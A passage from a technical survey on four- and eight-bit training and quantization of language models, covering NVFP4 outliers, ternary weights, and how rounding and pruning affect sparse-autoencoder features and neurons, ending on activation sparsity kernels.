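Suppose a block contains 6, 1.2, −0.4, 0.1 and twelve other small values. The scale is 1, and the four numbers become 6, 1, −0.5 and 0. Any value below 0.25 in magnitude becomes zero. If the first number is 60 instead of 6, the scale is 10 and the available magnitudes are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60. Now everything below 2.5 becomes zero, including the 1.2 and the −0.4, and a value of 3 would become 5. (Rounding the scale itself adds a small error. If the largest value in the tensor is 60, the first block's scale comes out as 0.98 instead of 1, and its 6 as 5.89.)

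In a vector of 4,096 channels, the value of 60 affects only the 15 other values in its block. With a single INT4 scale per token, it would cause every value below 4.3 in the other channels to round to zero. The 8-bit methods of 2022 could not give groups of channels their own scales. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can, because they multiply each 16-term partial sum by its own scales. They also run four-bit multiplications four to six times as fast as BF16 ones.

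BF16 rounds each number by at most 0.4% of its size, whatever its neighbours are. In NVFP4, whether a value of 1.2 rounds to zero depends on the 15 other numbers in its block. Each block groups consecutive channels, so shuffling the channels changes which values round to zero. In BF16, shuffling changes only the order of some additions.

Rotation also affects rounding error, but it doesn't always reduce it. Take a block with one 60 and fifteen values of 1 or −1, with random signs. NVFP4 keeps the 60 and rounds the rest to zero, for a total squared error of 15. A 16 × 16 Hadamard rotation turns the 60 into 15 or −15 in every position, and the small values then shift each position by about 1. The two largest magnitudes on the grid are now near 17 and 11, so the rounding errors are typically around 2, much larger than those shifts. The total squared error is more than three times what it was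 without rotation. Within a block, NVFP4 therefore represents one very large number more accurately than sixteen fairly large ones.

### Pretraining with NVFP4

NVIDIA tested the format by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model has 28 feed-forward layers, 6 attention layers and 28 Mamba-2 layers, which carry information between tokens in a running summary of the text. NVIDIA also trained the same architecture in FP8 for comparison.

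The NVFP4 model's loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 model's for the first 80% of training. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% as the learning rate fell towards the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The largest difference was in coding, where the NVFP4 model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%.

Training diverged when the researchers rounded every linear layer to four bits, so they kept 16% of these layers in BF16, most of them near the end of the network. Attention scores, normalization and activation functions also stay in higher precision, and the optimizer keeps its copy of the weights in FP32. The four-bit multiplications take rounded inputs but produce 16- or 32-bit outputs, so layers write to the residual stream at higher precision than they read from it. If one layer rounds away a weak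 feature because of a large neighbouring value, the feature is therefore still in the stream for later layers, although the same neighbour may cause them to round it away too.

Training a linear layer takes three multiplications:

Y = XW, dX = dY Wᵀ, dW = Xᵀ dY

X contains the inputs, with one row per token, and dX, dY and dW are gradients. The forward multiplication sums over input channels, the one for dX over output channels and the one for dW over tokens. The chip requires each block to lie along the dimension being summed, so 16 channels of one token share a scale in the forward pass, but 16 tokens of one channel share a scale when the chip computes dW. An outlier channel therefore makes neighbouring channels less accurate in the forward pass but not in the computation of dW.

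The first two multiplications both use the weights. If the blocks ran in a different direction in each, the chip would round the same weights in two ways, and the gradient would be for a slightly different function from the one the network computed. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale.

Gradients get two further treatments. The first is stochastic rounding, which chooses at random between the two nearest grid points, with the closer one more likely. A scaled value of 0.1, which ordinary rounding always turns into 0, becomes 0.5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.1, so small gradients add up correctly over many steps. Stochastic rounding was essential for the 12-billion-parameter model. In a smaller model, applying it to weights or activations made training diverge, probably because each individual error is larger than with ordinary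 rounding.

The second is a random Hadamard transform. The chip flips the signs of some entries at random, then applies a Hadamard rotation to groups of 16. As in QuaRot, transforming both factors leaves their product unchanged except for rounding. NVIDIA applies the transform only when computing dW, where the sum runs over tokens, so it mixes tokens within a channel but never mixes channels. The researchers also tried transforming the forward pass of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the loss got worse. They suspect that the transform adds more rounding error than it removes, as in the block with the 60.

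Most of the remaining gap comes from the forward pass, where the blocks consist of neighbouring channels. Switching only the forward pass to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens reduced the final gap from 1.5% to 0.5%.

Newer recipes have narrowed the gap but still need some BF16 layers. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined several published techniques, including a less noisy substitute for stochastic rounding and a choice of two scales for each block. After one trillion tokens, their 30-billion-parameter model came within 0.81% of BF16's loss, and their 8-billion-parameter model came within 1.2%. The smaller model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when they rounded every layer to four bits. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on, so short experiments with small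 models are a poor guide to the effects of four-bit training.

### Hot channels

Dong and colleagues tracked outliers during NVFP4 training in models with 340 million to 7 billion parameters. They use "channel" for any coordinate of a layer's input or output, not only of the residual stream. The large values drifted between channels from about step 400 to step 5,400 and had settled by about step 15,000. The channels with large values also become fixed in Pythia models, which were not trained in four bits, so this pattern is not unique to the format.

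The researchers trace the outliers to three parts of the network. In softmax attention, a head can give a token almost no weight only if the token's score is far below the others. During training, the largest score grew from about 4 to 10 while attention became more concentrated.

Linear attention replaces softmax with a running state S, which each token updates:

S_new = λS_old + kvᵀ, with λ = σ(g)^(1/16)

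Here k and v are the token's key and value, and σ maps any number g into the range from 0 to 1. The gate λ controls how much the model remembers. Forgetting nearly everything, with λ = 0.001, requires σ(g) = 10⁻⁴⁸, or g of about −110. Remembering nearly everything requires a large positive g, and observed values ranged from roughly −120 to 80. Linear attention had lower kurtosis than softmax attention over whole tensors, but extreme values still occurred within individual blocks, where they matter for NVFP4.

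The third source is SwiGLU, where a neuron's output can grow with the square of its input. The two matrices that multiply the input became more alike during training, which strengthens this effect.

Because the hot channels stop moving, a training program can find them once in a while and correct their errors at every step in between. Suppose an input x rounds to x̂ with error eₓ, and a weight w rounds to ŵ with error e_w. The exact product is

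wx = ŵx̂ + ŵeₓ + e_wx̂ + e_weₓ

Four-bit multiplication computes only the first term. The Hot-Channel Patch adds the second and third for the 9% of channels with the largest rounding errors. For example, in a block whose largest value is 60, an input of 46 rounds to 40. If its weight of 1.1 rounds to 1, the product is 40 instead of 50.6. The patch adds 6 and 4, which reduces the error to 0.6. In practice, the corrections are slightly less exact because the chip also rounds them to four bits.

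The full recipe, called CHON, reduced the loss gap relative to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.58% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with linear attention, trained on 60 billion tokens. It also raised training time from 85 to 93 GPU-hours. The patch probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, because CHON also keeps some sensitive attention matrices in BF16. A run listed with the patch but without CHON or Hadamard transforms had a gap of 1.04%, worse than NVIDIA's recipe alone.

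### FP8 training without outliers

Large channels are not inevitable in low-precision training. Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *µnit Scaling*, trained models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in FP8, using a design that keeps weights, activations and gradients at a typical size of about 1. Each layer normalizes its output instead of its input, and the residual connection takes a weighted sum:

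x_new = √(1 − τ) · x + √τ · f(x)

The squared coefficients add up to 1, so the stream doesn't grow with depth if x and f(x) are uncorrelated. In these models, τ is between 0.2 and 0.3. Training in FP8 ran 25 to 33% faster than in BF16. At 13 billion parameters, the loss was 2.119 in FP8 and 2.108 in BF16, while a standard model trained in FP8 failed to converge properly.

Narayan et al. compared activations in standard and µnit-scaled models over 32,768 tokens. The standard models had outliers in the inputs to attention and feed-forward blocks at every size, and the µnit-scaled models had none. All these models trained in FP8 with the Lion optimizer, which, like Adam, scales each weight's update separately. Neither the number format nor the optimizer can therefore explain the difference, and the researchers did not identify the mechanism. The Outlier Protected block from He et al. avoided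 outliers through similar changes.

µnit-scaled models also have no scales that depend on the largest value in a group. A large number can exceed the FP8 range, but it doesn't make its neighbours' grid coarser. Rounding still changes the neurons, because GELU, the smooth activation function in these models, gives small negative outputs for many inputs. In four-layer test models, up to 30% of GELU outputs rounded to zero in FP8, compared with 0.04% for ReLU, which already outputs exact zeros. Some GELU neurons therefore fall silent where they would have had a faint output in BF16.

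### Opposing pressures on large channels

In NVFP4, a large channel reduces the precision of the 15 other values in its block. If those values carry useful information, the network should perform better with a smaller outlier or with that information stored elsewhere. On this reasoning, four-bit training should discourage outlier channels and spread large features over many coordinates.

Training applies this pressure only indirectly. The backward pass treats rounding as if it left every number unchanged, so the gradient has no term for how one channel's size affects its neighbours' rounding grid. Backpropagation failed to exploit rounding in OpenAI's linear network for a similar reason. When a useful value rounds to zero, the gradient may increase that value until it no longer does, but it doesn't directly shrink the outlier that caused the rounding.

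Other parts of four-bit training favour large channels. The format stores the largest number in each block at close to 8-bit precision, because it sets the block's scale to fit that number. The Hot-Channel Patch reduces rounding errors in the channels where they do the most harm. Keeping these channels then does less harm, which removes a reason for training to eliminate them. Keeping the last layers in BF16 has a similar effect, since Dong and colleagues found the most extreme values there.

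It is unclear which pressure is stronger. Hot channels form in NVFP4 despite the rounding error they cause, but there seems to be no published comparison of how many form in NVFP4 and in a matching BF16 model. Researchers could also check whether channels that share a block with a hot channel carry less information than channels in other blocks. If they do, the format has influenced where the network places its features, though this would not show whether the features have become easier to name.

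### Features in models trained in FP8 and FP4

No published study appears to have compared sparse autoencoder features, or people's labels for neurons, between otherwise identical models trained in BF16 and in FP8 or FP4. Researchers have mostly measured loss, test scores and the size of activations. *CurveFP* (2026), for example, reports three matched pairs of BF16 and FP8 models with 128 million parameters. Each pair started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order. These pairs would be ideal for comparing features, but the paper compares their perplexity, which was 22.49 for BF16 and 22.62 for FP8. When the FP8-trained models ran in BF16, their perplexity was 22.54, so a little under half of the gap came from differences in what the models had learned.

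*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, examines attention in a 14-billion-parameter model. Further training changed the attention patterns by almost the same amount in FP8 and BF16. The average divergence per head, which measures how far two sets of attention weights differ, was 0.000219 in FP8 and 0.000222 in BF16. "FP8" here means only that the program rounded the weights when it loaded them. Two models can also change by the same amount in different ways, so the figures don't show that they learned the same patterns.

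Dong and colleagues came closest to measuring superposition. They used squared correlations to measure how much the vocabulary items' directions in the unembedding matrix overlap. The overlap was much lower after NVFP4 training than after BF16 training. They suggest that a four-bit network can't make the fine adjustments needed to keep densely packed features apart, so it represents fewer features in nearly perpendicular directions.

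If that were true of features throughout the network, four-bit models might be easier to interpret, but the evidence is weak. The recipe keeps this output matrix in high precision, so any effect of rounding must have reached it through the other layers. Vocabulary directions may not represent the features inside the network, and the researchers did not test their explanation. Like effective rank, overlap doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so a lower value doesn't show whether the directions align with channels. Overlap also varied with architecture, and was lower in a model with linear attention than in one with softmax attention even when both were trained in BF16.

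### Ternary weights

Ternary models restrict weights even further. Each weight in their transformer layers is −1, 0 or 1, which amounts to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, as *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) explains. BitNet b1.58, the best-known design, divides each weight by the average magnitude in its matrix and rounds the result to the nearest of these values, so weights with a magnitude below half the average become zero. During training, the optimizer updates a more precise copy of the weights, and the backward pass skips the rounding step.

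A neuron with ternary weights adds some channels, subtracts others and ignores the rest, but a list of those channels explains little if the channels themselves have no clear meaning. Outliers can also occur in models with ternary weights. *BitNet v2* (2025) describes outlier channels in the inputs to two of the matrices in each transformer layer, including the one that takes the neurons' outputs, and applies a Hadamard transform to those inputs before rounding them. Also, not every part of such a model is ternary. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examines a model that keeps its vocabulary table in BF16, which brings its average to 6.47 bits per parameter on disk.

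Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, tested whether discrete weights lead to more readable algorithms. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier researchers had worked out how an ordinary one-layer transformer does this. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and combines the angles with identities such as

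cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives the highest score to the answer c for which the angle of a + b − c is zero. Li hoped that networks with weights of only −1 and 1, or −1, 0 and 1, would find a simpler, discrete method.

Li concluded that discrete weights had, if anything, made the networks harder to interpret. The binary and ternary networks again relied on a few frequencies, in the table of input vectors and in the output scores, but the patterns were noisier than in the full-precision network. A simple formula with a single frequency explained less of each neuron's behaviour in the binary network than in the full-precision one, with the ternary network in between.

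These results come from one toy task, and the input and output tables kept full precision because training failed otherwise. Li also used tools designed to detect the full-precision algorithm, so a variant of that algorithm could look like noise. The circular patterns are still good evidence that the networks did not switch to a simple discrete method.

Li also argued more generally that ternary networks are unlikely to learn better algorithms, because a full-precision network can copy the weights of any ternary one. This argument concerns what ternary networks can compute, but readability depends on which of many possible solutions training finds, and restricting the weights could change which one it finds. Li proposed looking for familiar mechanisms in ternary language models, such as the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, but no later study appears to have done so.

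## What quantization does to the features inside a trained model

Most models that run in four or eight bits were trained in 16 bits, and engineers then rounded the weights so that the models would fit on cheaper hardware. Interpretability researchers usually study the 16-bit original. If they find a feature that fires on insecure code, a company may want to monitor that feature in a product that runs on a four-bit copy. The monitor works only if the feature survived the rounding, and benchmark scores aren't enough to tell whether it did.

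### Measuring features with a frozen autoencoder

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested feature survival directly in Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. For one layer of each model's residual stream, Duan took a published sparse autoencoder and kept it fixed. The original model and its rounded copies then processed the same tokens, 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. For each feature, the SAE gives a strength xₜ at token t in the original and yₜ in the copy. The feature's score is the correlation between the two:

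c = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

Duan classes a feature as surviving if c is above 0.9, degraded if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if c is below 0.5. Duan counts only features that fire on more than one token in 1,000 in the original model, which leaves 5,688 for Pythia and 7,144 for Gemma.

These thresholds are easier to judge in terms of noise. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature's strength, then

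c = 1 / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance)

A score of 0.9 corresponds to noise with 48% of the signal's standard deviation, and a score of 0.5 to noise with 173%, so a surviving feature can be fairly noisy. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. A feature whose strength halves on every token still scores 1, even though an alarm with a fixed threshold would now miss many cases.

Duan rounded each weight to the nearest grid point, with one scale for each output of a matrix. The embedding tables, normalization and activations stayed in higher precision.

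| Weights | Pythia-70M features surviving | Pythia-70M perplexity | Gemma-2-2B features surviving | Gemma-2-2B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Features blur before they disappear. At INT6, nearly half of Gemma's features were degraded but none were damaged. At INT4, 54.7% were damaged.

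The percentages depend on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9, 80% of Pythia's features survive INT6, and with 0.95 only 44% do. The figures in the table come from Pythia's layer 4. At layer 2 of the same INT6 copy, 99.95% of features survive. The difference between layers may arise because errors build up from one layer to the next, but each layer also has its own SAE, which could account for part of it.

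### Better perplexity, worse features

At INT7, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its features degraded. The improvement recurred in five separate samples of text, so it was not a sampling accident. It also persisted when Duan gave the model up to 2,048 tokens of context instead of 256. In that test, even INT6 improved perplexity by 3.4%, although only half the features had survived.

Duan suggests that mild rounding may act as regularization, but does not establish the cause. The original Gemma model's poor baseline is a reason for caution. Its perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 with the longer context, while Pythia, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, scored 68 on the same collection of text. The two models split text into different tokens, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap as large as 459 to 68 in the smaller model's favor suggests that something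 in the evaluation was wrong for Gemma. When a model predicts that badly, a small disturbance can help by accident, for instance by making wrong predictions less confident.

The INT7 result shows that perplexity and feature scores can move in opposite directions, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in a model that is working normally. Pythia's perplexity got worse at every step, although at INT7 it rose only 2.3% while 13.7% of features degraded. Gemma's features degraded only mildly at INT7, with a median correlation of 0.95.

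### Which features survive

Features that activate more strongly are more likely to survive quantization. Duan sorted features into four equal groups by their peak activation in the original model. At INT6, survival rose from 13% in the weakest group to 96% in the strongest for Pythia, and from 5% to 92% for Gemma. A simple regression on four statistics of the original features, including peak activation and firing rate, predicted survival well. Given one surviving and one non-surviving feature from Gemma, it ranked the survivor higher 97% of the time. Researchers could therefore identify the features most at risk before quantizing the model.

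The formula above explains much of this, since the same noise does more harm to a weak signal. The SAE can also magnify the error. Gemma's SAE uses the JumpReLU activation function, which outputs zero up to a learned threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. If the threshold is 2, an input of 2.1 produces 2.1. If rounding lowers that input to 1.9, the output is 0, so an error of about 10% erases the feature at that token. The same error of 0.2 would hardly change a feature that usually fires at 20.

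Duan also compared rounding with pruning, which sets weights to zero. Pruning the smallest 17.5% of Pythia's weights, or 16% of Gemma's, raised perplexity by roughly as much as INT6 did. Of the features that failed under at least one treatment, 86% failed under both in Pythia and 79% in Gemma. If the treatments had affected features independently, the overlap would have been about 24% in Pythia and 37% in Gemma. An overlap this high suggests that little of the damage is specific to rounding weights to a number grid, though Duan did not check whether features closer to a coordinate axis fare better.

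### Counting neurons

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They compared models of up to 7 billion parameters with 8-bit and 4-bit copies made with bitsandbytes, a widely used software library. They measured feed-forward neurons in the first, middle and last layers.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, changed little and in no consistent direction. The share of dead neurons, whose output stays at or near zero across a whole dataset, also barely changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

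Singh and Sajjad found that quantizing Microsoft's Phi-2 to 4 bits reduced the number of neuron pairs with a correlation above 0.8 from 907,352 to 781,583. In Llama-2 7B, the number rose slightly, from 21,644 to 23,315. They had expected rounding to make neurons more redundant, because different values can land on the same grid point.

Results for neuron contributions were also mixed. The researchers counted the neurons that contributed most to answers on a set of yes-or-no questions. At 4 bits, the count rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The researchers suggest that small models use more neurons after quantization and larger models use fewer. However, Llama-2 7B does not fit this pattern, and five models tested on one dataset are weak evidence for it.

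These results don't contradict Duan's. All the neuron measurements are totals, which can stay the same even when individual neurons change. For example, a layer could have 1,000 dead neurons before rounding and a different 1,000 after. Singh and Sajjad did not match neurons one by one, so their results rule out wholesale changes in how a layer operates but can't show that a particular neuron still responds to the same texts.

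Explanations of single predictions can also change even when the predictions stay the same. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) examines image classifiers with LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an image influenced a prediction. At INT4, the correlation between the LIME maps and the originals was 0.98 for DenseNet-161, 0.56 for ResNet-18 and 0.28 for MobileNet-V2, so the effect depends heavily on the architecture. Language models' explanations of their own answers seem to degrade less. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantization lowered the quality of these explanations by at most 4.4%.

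### How a network hides damage

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured why outputs can change less than the parts that produce them. Their models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads find "Mary" earlier in the sentence and raise its score. Later heads, called copy-suppression heads, partly cancel this by lowering the score of the name about to be predicted. If the first heads weaken, the suppression weakens too, and other parts of the network may also adjust. The researchers write this as

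H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the relief from weaker suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization.

Rounding ten of these heads in Pythia-410M to four bits, with a deliberately poor grid, reduced their contribution to Mary's lead over John by 1.70 units. The lead itself shrank by only 0.54, because the rest of the network offset about two-thirds of the loss.

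Larger models compensated less. With a better grid and roughly similar damage, 55% of the loss reached the output in the 410-million-parameter model and 91% in the 12-billion-parameter model, with some variation in between. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a small model's components are intact, and it gives little assurance about a larger version. The experiments cover one narrow task and left the copy-suppression heads unrounded, though ordinary quantization would affect them too.

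### Factual recall with GPTQ and AWQ

Duan's plain rounding is cruder than the methods engineers normally use at four bits, such as GPTQ and AWQ. AWQ rescales the weights so that the ones that multiply large activations lose less precision. No study appears to have repeated Duan's test on models quantized with either method, but two studies of factual recall examined the internals of such models in other ways.

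In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models for facts such as a person's mother or a company's chief executive. The table gives the percentage of questions that two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered correctly.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 63.3 | 73.1 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 63.2 | 73.0 |
| bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 60.7 | 70.3 |
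| AWQ, 4 bits | 60.6 | 70.6 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 60.1 | 25.2 |

Four-bit rounding usually lowered scores by two or three points. The drop to 25.2 is probably not typical of GPTQ, because the researchers downloaded ready-made quantized models and this one may be faulty.

To look for the cause, they scored each neuron by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer. They took the 300 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons in the original model, used the lowest of those scores as a cutoff, and counted how many neurons in the quantized copies still reached it. Fewer than 300 did, and the largest losses were in the last layers.

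Wang and colleagues also found that quantization sometimes improved recall. Llama3-8B answered 4.5% of two-step questions correctly at full precision, 20.9% in a version listed as 8-bit GPTQ and 19.6% with AWQ. They suggest that noise from rounding may have helped. But the 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes versions scored only 2.9% and 3.1%, so a difference in how the downloaded versions were set up seems a more likely cause.

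Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. Of 7,777 facts that the original recalled, the four-bit copy missed 2,116, or 27%. The right answer usually stayed among the copy's top five candidates. The researchers then took the copy's residual vector at the last token of the subject ("France" in "The capital of France is") and replaced it with the original's. Replacing it in the early layers substantially raised the probability of the right answer, so the later layers could still use the signal. The same replacement had no effect on a two-bit copy.

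Keeping just the first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68% of the missed facts. This fits the losses Wang and colleagues saw in late layers, because an error can enter early and show up only where the model assembles its answer. In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, however, sensitivity to rounding was spread evenly over the layers.

### Destroyed or moved

A frozen SAE can't distinguish a feature that rounding destroyed from one whose direction has changed. In the extreme case, QuaRot rotates the residual stream without losing any features, but an SAE without the matching rotation would fail on nearly all of them.

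Rounding is unlikely to move features on that scale. Duan left the embedding and unembedding tables unchanged, so the stream starts and ends in the same coordinates as before. Zhou and colleagues also measured movement. They took the 50 directions along which activations vary most, in the original (V) and in the copy (V′), and computed

similarity = (1/50) Σ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of VᵀV′. The result is 1 if both sets span the same space, and about 0.01 for random sets in 4,096 dimensions. It stayed above 0.8 in the four-bit copy, even for facts the copy missed, and fell to nearly zero at two bits. A second measure, which rotation doesn't affect, also collapsed at two bits, so the two-bit copy had not merely rotated its representations.

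At four bits, the main directions stay roughly in place, but weak features may not. The 50 directions account for more than 90% of the variation, and the features that Duan found most fragile may lie largely outside them. GPTQ may not preserve those features either, because it minimises the error in each layer's output on sample text, and strong, common activations contribute most to that error.

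Researchers could test this by training a new linear readout for each feature on the quantized copy's activations, with the feature's activation strengths in the original model as the target. If the new readout works where the frozen SAE fails, the feature has moved. If both fail, the feature is no longer linearly readable at that layer.

### Old and new dictionaries for pruned models

Training a new SAE on the compressed model is another way to look for features that have moved. Two studies did this with pruned models, not quantized ones. Both used Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight magnitude and typical input size.

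Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma's residual stream, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, while one trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. For feed-forward outputs, the figures were 63.1% and 75.0%, but the original SAE was better at separating related attributes, such as a city's country and its language. They conclude that researchers often don't need to retrain the SAE, and leave quantized models to future work.

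An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model no longer works. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied an official SAE to Gemma 3 1B after Wanda pruning had removed half the model's weights. The unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, while the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. A few very large activation values may account for most of the variance, in which case an SAE can score well by reproducing mainly those values.

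Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on pruned models and looked for matching directions in the old and new dictionaries. When they pruned 30% of the weights with Wanda, they matched 67% of features in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the smallest 30% of weights instead, they matched 52% and 21%. Rare features appeared to survive far better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B pruned with the second method, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth.

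Their own control experiment casts doubt on these percentages. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds matched on only 1 to 4% of features. Pruning can't make two SAEs more alike than training both on the unpruned model would, so the much higher matches probably reflect a shared seed, which gives both SAEs the same starting weights. Rare features receive few updates in training and may stay near those weights. Duan's frozen SAE avoids this problem and also shows more damage among frequently firing features, so the pattern may be real, but its size is uncertain.

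These studies test whether explanations of the original model's features still apply after quantization. None had people label the quantized model's features from scratch. A quantized model with its own SAE could be as easy to interpret as the original, even if many of the old labels no longer fit.

### Binary features in the interpreting tool

Researchers can also use coarse numbers on purpose, in the SAE itself. Many SAE features have a clear meaning only when they fire strongly. One feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, fires on documentation inside Python code in the top seven-tenths of its range, and on unrelated text below that. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to remove this ambiguity by allowing each feature only two values, on and off:

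x̂ = W_dec · Binarise(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)) + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values (for example, k = 32) and sets the rest to zero. Binarise then turns every positive value into 1. This step has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped function instead. Most of the experiments used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

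To score readability, a language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used that description to judge whether the feature was active in new examples. The binary transcoders for SmolLM2-135M matched or beat the continuous ones at every layer and every k when scores were compared as an unweighted average over features.

The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fire. Some binary features fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no continuous feature in the layer they examined fired on more than 10%. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while one scores 0.5 and fires on 50%. Weighting by frequency lowers the average score from 0.90 to 0.57.

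Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once carried by weak activations moved into these constantly firing features. The binary versions also reconstructed activations less accurately and worsened the language model's predictions more when substituted for the original layer. The researchers don't recommend them for most purposes.

The scores are inflated. One binary feature with a perfect score fires on words such as "search" and "quest" but misses some occurrences of them. The test rarely detects these misses because its inactive examples are random passages, few of which contain the relevant words.

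In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features still scored higher after weighting, 0.80 against 0.66 on one version of the test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another. The comparison uses only one training run of each kind, so it is too early to say whether the problem of constantly firing features shrinks in larger models.

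## Sparse activations and readable neurons

A neuron whose output is exactly zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so a chip can skip the weights that would multiply its output. The savings could be large, since *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward layers can hold over two-thirds of a large model's parameters and do over 80% of its arithmetic. Interpretability researchers also want zeros, because a person can read through 30 active neurons on a token but not 8,000, and because a limit on active neurons makes it harder for a network to spread one feature over many of them.

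### Zeros that chips can use

Suppose every feature is present on 0.1% of tokens. A neuron that responds to one feature is zero on 99.9% of tokens, and a neuron that responds to ten unrelated features is still zero on about 99%. By skipping zeros, a chip could save almost as much computation on the second neuron as on the first, but a person can give a clear label only to the first.

A graphics processor can skip zeros efficiently only if they are grouped. It processes many tokens at once, and can skip loading a neuron's weights only if the neuron is zero for all of them. If a neuron fires at random on 1% of tokens, the chance that it is zero for a whole block of 128 tokens is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. To skip more, the program has to pack the nonzero values together, and *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) points out that converting to a packed format also takes time.

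Predicting which neurons will be zero can also save a chip from computing their inputs. Some methods train a small predictor to do this. As *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this can save work in every part of the layer, but the predictor takes time to run and is sometimes wrong.

The most useful zeros for speed can lie outside the network's original coordinates. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates activations, then sets the small ones to zero. A zero in the rotated coordinates lets the chip skip a column of weights just as well as a zero in the original ones, but each rotated coordinate mixes many original coordinates.

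### ReLU, smooth activations and ReLU again

Transformers with ReLU become sparse through ordinary training, so that only a small fraction of their neurons are active on any given token. Cetin and colleagues cite *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, a 2022 paper by Li, You and others, as one of the works that documented this. *BitSparse* (2026) tracked sparsity during the training of a 162-million-parameter model with squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. About half the activation values were zero at the start, as expected if random weights give positive and negative inputs equally often. The share rose quickly to 82%. It was 92.7% in Nemotron-H-8B, a fully trained model with the same activation function.

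Most recent models use smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU instead of ReLU, usually in gated layers like SwiGLU, so their neurons almost never output exactly zero. For an input of −1, ReLU gives 0 and SiLU gives −0.27. Cetin and colleagues describe the gain in quality from this switch as minor but consistent.

Interest in ReLU returned when the cost of running models became a larger concern. *ReLU Strikes Back*, a 2023 paper by Mirzadeh and others, argued for using ReLU's zeros to speed up language models. Engineers can also put ReLU into models trained with a smooth activation function. *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* (2025) summarises earlier studies as finding 70 to 90% sparsity with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. These studies measured speed and accuracy and did not aim for readability.

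### Kernels for sparse feed-forward layers

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. Cetin and colleagues, from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, wrote kernels for SwiGLU layers with ReLU in place of SiLU. Neuron by neuron, such a layer computes

y = Σₙ ReLU(x · gₙ)(x · uₙ)dₙ

where gₙ and uₙ are neuron n's two sets of input weights and dₙ is its output weights. If the gate ReLU(x · gₙ) is zero, the whole term vanishes.

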